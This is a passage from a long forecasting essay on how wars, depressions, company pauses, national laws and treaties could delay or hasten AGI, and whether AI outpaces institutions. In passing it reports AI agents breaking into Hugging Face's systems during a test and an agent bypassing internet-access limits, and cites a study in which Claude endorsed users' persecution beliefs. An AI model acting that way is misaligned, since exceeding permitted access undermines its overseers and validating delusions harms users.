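Most of the 12 don't exist yet. As of mid-2026 only the first is producing chips, with a process several years behind TSMC's best. TSMC's finance chief told The Business Times that moving the newest technology abroad would take at least a year even if the company hurried. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that chips made in Arizona would have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging until the Arizona site could package them, and they thought meaningful independence from Taiwan unlikely before 2030. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan.

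The damage from a war therefore depends heavily on when it happens. A war in 2027 would leave the world with a small fraction of its normal supply of AI chips. A war in the mid-2030s might leave considerably more, since TSMC expected to have about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona even under its earlier, smaller American plan.

### Twenty months or fifteen years

Published estimates of the setback differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report in which other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a 2022 discussion in which world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

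The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up with TSMC could mean making chips as good as TSMC's, which a rival might do on one production line while still years away from making as many. The 15-year figure is about volume. It also assumes a larger loss, that of the entire Taiwanese chip industry, including its suppliers and engineers. On that view, replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, and staff at the new factories would have to learn for themselves how to get good yields.

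Both figures could be right. Suppose Samsung matches TSMC's quality after 20 months but makes only a tenth as many chips. If it then doubles its output every two years, it will need almost seven more years to reach TSMC's pre-war volume, or more than eight years in all.

Fifteen years now looks too long, because the estimate predates the Arizona plants and the recent rush to invest in AI chips, and some of TSMC's engineers already work abroad. But 20 months looks too short for the whole recovery, since the car-chip shortage lasted about three years with nearly every factory intact. If a war in the next few years destroyed Taiwan's factories, a reasonable guess is that supply would be severely reduced for three to eight years. Policymakers may not have a better estimate. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which most players did not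 know how long it would take to replace Taiwan's supply, or how much it would cost.

Even the pessimistic figure does not establish the survival condition for a date as distant as 2060. If a war began in 2028 and depressed output for 15 years, the industry would recover in 2043, 17 years before that date.

### The chips already installed

A war over Taiwan would cut off new chips, but data centres elsewhere would keep the ones they already have. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips when the war begins, and the number would otherwise have doubled every year. Factories outside Taiwan deliver 10 units in the first year, when the world had expected 100, and they raise their output by half each year after that. These numbers are invented, although a drop to a tenth is consistent with Taiwan's share of more than 90%. The delay then depends on how many chips AGI turns out to need:

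| Chips needed for AGI | Wait without a war | Wait with a war | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | none | none | none |
| 200 units | 1 year | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 800 units | 3 years | 8.8 years | 5.8 years |

In the first row, the chips are already in place and only the right algorithm is missing, so losing Taiwan causes no hardware delay.

Better algorithms would shorten the other delays. If they halve the number of chips required and do so every year, a project that needs 800 units today will take a year and a half without a war and about two and a half years with one. The delay caused by the war falls from almost six years to one. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers test new algorithms by running them on chips, and a shortage would slow that work.

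Developers also use a lot of their computing power to serve customers, and they could move some of it to research. A company that raised the share it spends on research from one fifth to three fifths would triple its research computing without buying more chips. If computing power doubles every year, that equals about 19 months of growth, although the company would lose much of its revenue. Older chips could help as well. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading model on them might cost 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest ones, or less. A government at war might pay that much even if a company would not.

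### War as a sponsor

Governments at war have strong reasons to fund AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that American or Chinese leaders might become convinced of AGI's importance during a conflict and start secret programmes like the Manhattan Project. A government could merge rival companies, pool their chips, pay for factories that are too risky for investors, and override planning rules. But the essay also warns that each side might attack the other's chip factories and data centres, which could delay AGI significantly.

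During the Second World War, British codebreakers had their first Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine, at work by early 1944 and ten of them by the end of the war. In 1943 the US Army commissioned ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating artillery tables. It could do about 5,000 additions a second and cost nearly $500,000, which a university would have struggled to raise in peacetime for an unproven design.

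The war set back other projects. In Iowa, John Atanasoff left his unfinished electronic computer in 1942 to do research for the Navy. In Berlin, an Allied air raid in 1943 destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had completed two years earlier. ENIAC was not ready until after the war, and Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so other engineers could learn little from it. Even so, the war probably sped up the development of electronic computing, mainly in countries whose factories escaped or survived the bombing.

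The Army could also buy the parts ENIAC needed, which an AI programme might not be able to do. ENIAC used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and American industry already made tubes in huge numbers for radios. If Taiwan were lost, a government with plenty of money would still find too few chips to buy.

In its first years, a Taiwan war would probably slow AI development overall. AI companies were already short of chips when Wei spoke, so extra state funding would mostly raise chip prices until new factories opened. Pooling chips would give the leading project a large one-time gain. A war that did not disrupt the chip supply could easily speed up AI development, since the extra government money could still buy chips.

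### What a depression does to invention

A war over Taiwan would also hurt the wider economy. On its website Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates the worldwide loss at $10 trillion for a full-scale conflict and $2.7 trillion for a blockade. The blockade would reduce world output by 2.8% in the first year. That is close to the fall of about 3% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. A depression would be much worse. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

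American manufacturers hired more researchers during the Depression, even though patent applications fell. Their laboratories employed about 6,300 scientists and engineers in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940. Chemists at DuPont first made nylon in 1935, and the economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. Yet patent applications in the United States fell from about 90,000 in 1929 to about 57,000 in 1933. One likely explanation is that independent inventors ran out of money, while large companies with steady profits kept their laboratories open.

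Frontier AI development also takes place mainly in companies, so a depression might not stop it. But it needs far more capital. DuPont could keep a team of chemists at work through a slump at modest cost, whereas an AI developer has to buy more chips every year to maintain its rate of progress. In another depression, researchers would probably keep having ideas while growth in computing power slowed sharply. How long this delayed AGI would depend on whether ideas or computing power was limiting progress.

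### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

The war with Iran in 2026 tested some of these links by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and a similar share of its liquefied natural gas trade. Chipmakers had particular reason to worry because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas, much of which came from Qatar through the strait. Qatar also produced about 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers.

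TSMC kept growing, with 12% more revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, which it credited to strong demand for its leading-edge processes (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It had told investors in April to expect sales growth of more than 30% for the year, according to Focus Taiwan, and its additional $100 billion for Arizona followed in July. AI development doesn't seem to have slowed either. Later in the year, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

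The war may still have done harm despite these figures. Revenue can rise because prices do, and TSMC might have grown faster in a quieter year. Chipmakers also keep stocks of important materials and have the profits to outbid other buyers for scarce gas and helium, so a shortage tends to reach them late, and a longer closure would have tested them more.

The episode also isn't evidence for or against the survival condition, because frontier development continued and institutions did not break down. It is more useful as a guide to how severe a shock has to be to count as a breakdown. A war that disrupts a large part of the world's energy trade can do great harm elsewhere without causing a years-long interruption in AI development. A forecaster who counted every such war as a breakdown would overstate the risk of delay.

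## How working institutions can delay AI on purpose

Governments that can keep the chip trade running can also restrict what companies do with the chips. To hold back AGI for decades by what Chalmers called "active prevention", governments would have to agree on a limit, check that everyone kept to it, and punish those who didn't. If there were no AGI by 2060 because a ban had held for thirty years, institutions would have worked unusually well, and the breakdown condition would be false.

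*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, lists four ways a race to AGI can end. An agreement or an outside force stops it, one party wins and then stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at about the same time. Either an agreement or mutual destruction could prevent AGI, but only mutual destruction involves institutional breakdown. The essay is pessimistic about reaching an agreement, which would need unprecedented coordination if it were between countries.

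### A pause by one company

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped or postponed parts of their work several times:

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
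| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks |

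OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halted release among the year's safety incidents, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers the postponed pretraining.

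If the leading AI company stops all work for a time while its rivals carry on as before, it delays the world's first AGI by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November essay that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News. If so, a leader that stopped for good would delay AGI by only a few months, unless its rivals had been relying on its discoveries.

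None of the pauses in the table stopped all work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because other research continues during the postponement, so Anthropic can start pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the gaps between companies are so short. If Lifland is right, though, the postponement barely weakens Anthropic's competitive position either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been worried.

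OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Two months later, the company published measurements from GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model. OpenAI may have pretrained both models before the pause, but there is little sign that the pause delayed the company by more than weeks.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The wait would apply to every new model, so the delays would add up. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The mathematician Olle Häggström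 considers the rule hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models once self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days.

### Limits that companies share

Several companies could gain more time by pausing together than one could alone, because the relevant lead would then be their lead over the nearest company that hadn't joined. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposed an early version of this. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and the other developers would learn of the result and pause as well.

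On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Perplexity would have been a poor guide to recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the gains came from later stages of training. Pachocki did suggest combining perplexity with other measurements.

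OpenAI repeated the idea on 30 November, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Any such deal might also need government help. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

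### Limits set by one country

A government can impose delays on companies that would never delay voluntarily. The United States did so in 2026, though mainly by restricting access to finished models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Such restrictions can delay transformative AI, which depends on AI being used. They delay AGI much less, because a company can keep training models and using them for its own research.

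In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would also cover work inside AI companies. It would include risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, and a power to block training or deployment when safety hasn't kept up. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that applying the waiting period to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would take effect without regulators first having to judge how dangerous each model is.

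Congress has not passed a law of this kind. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and none of those provisions limits how fast a company may develop AI, so it has not delayed anything so far. It could still help if the auditors gain enough access to check whether companies comply with a later agreement on pace.

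Trump opposes stronger measures. At a summit in China in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

Even a strict American law would leave developers in other countries free to continue. Amodei estimates that the United States is usually six to twelve months ahead of China, so by acting alone it could delay the world's first AGI by roughly that long. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would probably use up the whole American lead. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from copying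 American models, which might lengthen the lead, but he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China.

### An agreement between countries

In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and the companies kept training. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed a later letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

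In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi endorses the letter as a request to prepare.

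Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than Amodei's year or two. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

Computing power is the most practical thing for a treaty to limit. A large training run needs many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Since so few companies make the chips, inspectors could count them at the factory and then check that they reached registered data centres. Research on algorithms is much easier to conceal, and it can make a fixed cap ineffective. If AGI needs ten times as much computing power as the treaty allows, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, the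 cap stops working after 3.3 years. If the requirement halves only every three years, because researchers have fewer chips for testing their ideas, the cap lasts about ten years. After that, governments would have to lower the cap or restrict the research itself.

The United States and China are a long way from such a treaty, and neither has agreed to slow down any AI development. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both a day later, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack.

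The US Treasury secretary told CNBC that when Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement mentioned the agreement. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chinese state media have also been hostile to pacing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times describing Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

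A treaty would then have to last. A ban that began in 2030 would have a 21% chance of surviving until 2060 if its chance of failing each year were 5%, and a 55% chance if it were 2%. A successful ban could therefore explain the absence of AGI in 2060, but only if governments first reached an agreement that now looks unlikely and then kept it through about seven American presidential terms.

### Competition and verification

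The usual objection to deliberate delay is that competition makes restraint unstable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus in the industry that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. *Keep the Future Human* makes the same point about countries. Whenever anyone in the United States proposes caution, someone will answer that China would rush ahead, and people in China can say the same about the United States.

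Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose each company gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does. If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the profits come with a serious risk of disaster, a company should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so.

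Verification could be enough with a value of 2, since each company mainly needs to know what the other is doing, but a value of 4 also requires a penalty for cheating. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be worth more than 2 to outweigh the gain from cheating.

The companies' statements fit the lower value better. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company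 does what it says. Promises are easy to make, and companies can revoke the access of evaluators they invited. But Amodei says some have begun work at Anthropic, which is more than earlier calls for a pause achieved.

Governments are harder to reassure. Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and someone who believes that will expect to gain a lot by racing while others hold back. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic couldn't detect a secret programme in a Chinese or American military laboratory. Chip inspections might find a large one, but the other side would still need a credible threat of punishment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after ratifying it.

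### How a crisis could bring AGI forward

If lasting restraint depends on strong institutions, damage to those institutions could make AGI arrive sooner. For example, a trade dispute could end all talks between the United States and China, or a political crisis could leave American regulators without the staff or authority to inspect AI companies. This would be milder than an institutional breakdown. Taiwan's factories would keep running and investors would keep paying for data centres, so frontier development would continue with nobody able to slow it down.

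Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI by 2040 has a 70% chance without a lasting international agreement to delay it and a 20% chance with one. If governments have a 30% chance of reaching an agreement, the overall chance of AGI by 2040 is 0.7 × 70% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 55%. A crisis that cuts the chance of an agreement to 5% raises the overall chance of AGI to 67.5%. But if the crisis also disrupts chips or funding, it could make AGI less likely overall. In this example, that happens if the chance of AGI without an agreement falls from 70% to below about 57%.

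A 30% chance of a lasting agreement is generous, given how little the two governments have agreed on so far. If the chance is only 5% now and a crisis reduces it to zero, the chance of AGI by 2040 rises only from 67.5% to 70%.

The effect would be much larger once a ban was in force. Suppose governments ban AGI by treaty in 2030, when it is three years of work away, and the treaty collapses in 2045 with most data centres intact. AGI could then arrive by 2048, or sooner if permitted research had continued. If the treaty had survived, there might still be no AGI in 2060.

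## Whether AI progress is outrunning institutions

People who say that AI is outrunning institutions often mean that the rules will come too late, since a law or treaty can delay AGI only if it takes effect before AGI exists. Some mean that states, universities and international bodies are slowly decaying, and that AGI will arrive before the decay is bad enough to prevent AGI. Others mean that AI itself is weakening institutions.

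Only the claim that AI weakens institutions bears directly on the date of AGI, because weakened institutions might eventually break down and interrupt AI development. If rules lag behind AI, governments lose a way to delay it, but this affects the date only if they would have used it.

### Slow decay

*Keep the Future Human* describes a handful of companies racing to build AGI in a society with "increasingly weak and even dysfunctional core institutions". Suppose this decay reduced the amount of useful AI research by 2% every year, because universities, courts and trade all worked slightly worse. This is a pessimistic assumption, since the amount has been growing fast. If AGI needed ten more years of work at today's pace, it would take about 11, and if it needed 40, it would take about 80. If it needed 50, it would never arrive, because the shrinking amounts of research would never add up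 to 50 years of work at today's pace.

Slow decay is therefore a serious obstacle only if AGI is already far away, as someone with a median date in the 2070s believes. Someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s can mostly ignore slow decay and worry about sudden shocks instead, such as a war over Taiwan.

### How far AI moves while a law waits

METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, that duration doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, including those in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), although the institute used tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

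The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For stand-alone systems, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the same two dates. If the length of the tasks that the best AI can do doubles every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the delay, for example from one working day to more than three working weeks.

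Even the postponement took about eight months to take effect. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

California moved much faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and its first duties applied from 1 January 2026. But the state had been trying to regulate frontier AI since February 2024, when a legislator introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The table shows how much the length of tasks would grow over each of these periods:

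| Period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from signature to first duties | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| EU high-risk duties, from old date to new date | 16 months | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| California, from the introduction of SB 1047 to the first duties under SB 53 | 23 months | 54 times | 10 times |

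SB 53 passed quickly partly because it requires little. It makes a few large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit what they may build. Laws that cover thousands of businesses tend to be delayed. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, but legislators postponed its requirements before any took effect.

The factor of 16 in this comparison is an extrapolation. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level by the spring of 2026. Four more doublings would take them to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, and all of that growth would be outside the range METR trusts. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI also suggest that progress on real research tasks has been slower.

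The EU also kept to much of its timetable. The law firm CMS (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers, have applied since August 2025. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the EU's AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties mainly concern how businesses use AI, so postponing them may bring transformative AI slightly closer but has little effect on the date of AGI.

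Better AI doesn't always make a rule obsolete. A duty to have a person oversee hiring software still applies when the software can do tasks 16 times as long, though the person may find the oversight harder. Technical thresholds become outdated faster. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Better algorithms will make that threshold less useful, and they would do the same to a treaty's cap on computing power.

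Institutions do lag behind AI progress, but the main reason governments haven't slowed AGI is that few of them want to. A government that wanted to restrict frontier AI development could probably do so within a year. California put a signed law into effect in three months, and in 2026 the US government used existing export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. But if AGI is only two or three years away, a government that changes its mind late may not have time to act.

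### How AI could weaken institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Voters and consumers have some explicit influence, but a government also depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so even a dictator needs enough people to cooperate.

AI could remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI produces most of a country's output, most tax revenue will come from AI profits, and the government will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automated weapons might carry out an order to fire on a crowd that soldiers could refuse, and better surveillance could let the police stop protests before they begin. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may be unable to understand their rights without AI. Governments would have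 strong reasons to accept these changes, since AI administrators would be cheaper than human ones and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals.

Institutions may not keep each other in check. If workers lost their jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax.

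Most of this is argument rather than evidence. The paper does give some figures on how much the US economy depends on people. Labour has received about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These figures show how much people could lose, but not that they have begun to lose it because of AI. The paper predicts what would happen next by analogy with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The analogy is reasonable but imperfect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a strong democracy, probably because it already was one, although it also kept taxing its citizens heavily. The paper suggests ways to measure the problem, such as tracking AI's share of output, but mostly leaves them for future work.

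Even if the argument is right, institutions would not break down. According to the paper, societal systems "may continue functioning" without needing people. A government that no longer needed its citizens could still protect chip factories and might find it easier to build data centres where residents object, so frontier development could speed up.

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI directly damages civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the press. They say these institutions adapt because people inside them argue, learn from each other and challenge bad decisions. In their view, AI erodes people's expertise, bypasses their decision-making and isolates them from one another. A court that uses AI to decide cases faster, for example, could end up with judges who have never learned to spot a weak argument.

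Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* stresses Hartzog and Silbey's claim that most of this harm comes from AI working as intended. If so, preventing misuse won't help much. They call current AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions, which is a very strong forecast to base on a technology's design. To support it, one would want evidence that courts or universities that rely heavily on AI get worse over time compared with those that don't. Even the legal review site Jotwell, which recommends the article, warns that readers unenthusiastic about AI may find much to disagree with.

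*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some cases Claude endorsed a user's belief that people were persecuting them, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

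In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with such cases more highly than average, so a company that trains its models on ratings could make the problem worse. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm to individuals, so it is weak evidence about how AI affects courts or parliaments.

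### From erosion to breakdown

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has suggested that AI could slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts, like *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence.

This assumption fits *Gradual Disempowerment* well enough, because institutions keep working in that story, but it doesn't fit a collapse. If AI damaged banks, power grids or the chip trade, AI companies would have less money and fewer chips, so they would struggle to build the more powerful systems that would do further damage. The damage would therefore tend to limit itself, though perhaps only after a great deal of harm.

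Erosion would probably take decades, so AGI could easily arrive before the damage was bad enough to delay it. Erosion is more likely to delay AGI if AI spreads everywhere but stays below human level for a long time. *Keep the Future Human* describes some dangers that could act faster, such as self-replicating malware, or financial markets that move too quickly for anyone to supervise. Progress towards AGI might also raise the risk of war.

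### The case that institutions are slowing AI down

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the usual view that AI is outrunning institutions. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but they expect its effects to take decades (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*) because people and institutions will be slow to adopt it.

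They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organizations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity is the standard example. At first, many factory owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

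*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written in September 2025, argues that making a product available to millions of people does not mean they will use it. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In many jobs, earlier technology has already sped up the parts that software can help with, and the remaining delays come from regulation or other outside constraints. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on decades-old technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

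If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the factor of 16 is much less alarming. Governments would have more time than the growth of AI's abilities suggests, because they could act when businesses start to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so an impressive new model wouldn't prove them wrong.

Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, made a similar point in January 2026. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he said that forecasters were beginning to notice the "enormous inertia in the real world", which he expects to delay any complete transformation of society. In the same article, the policy researcher Andrea Castagna gave a military example, saying that having a superintelligent computer doesn't mean you can fit it into strategic plans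 written over 20 years. The *AI 2027* team had just moved its forecasts later and has since moved them earlier again, but faster progress in the laboratory doesn't change Murray and Castagna's point, which was mainly about how the world would respond.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are also sceptical. In their essay *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock writers who treat AGI as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind.

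The argument has a weak point on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks, like its benefits, come from deploying it rather than developing it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test, so the damage did not depend on any customer adopting them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still depart later from the path of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

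### What businesses did in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would quadruple over the same period. If adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI.

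Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change, but it shows the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Writing code is only part of the work, and other steps became the bottleneck.

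These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor, but a count of firms using AI doesn't measure how much each one uses it. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly doubled between 2025 and August 2026, when The Business Times put it above $40 billion, so existing customers may well be using AI much more. Older figures in slides by Narayanan show that use had room to grow, since about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A technology that spreads slowly to new firms could still change a few industries quickly.

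### Why slow adoption delays AGI less

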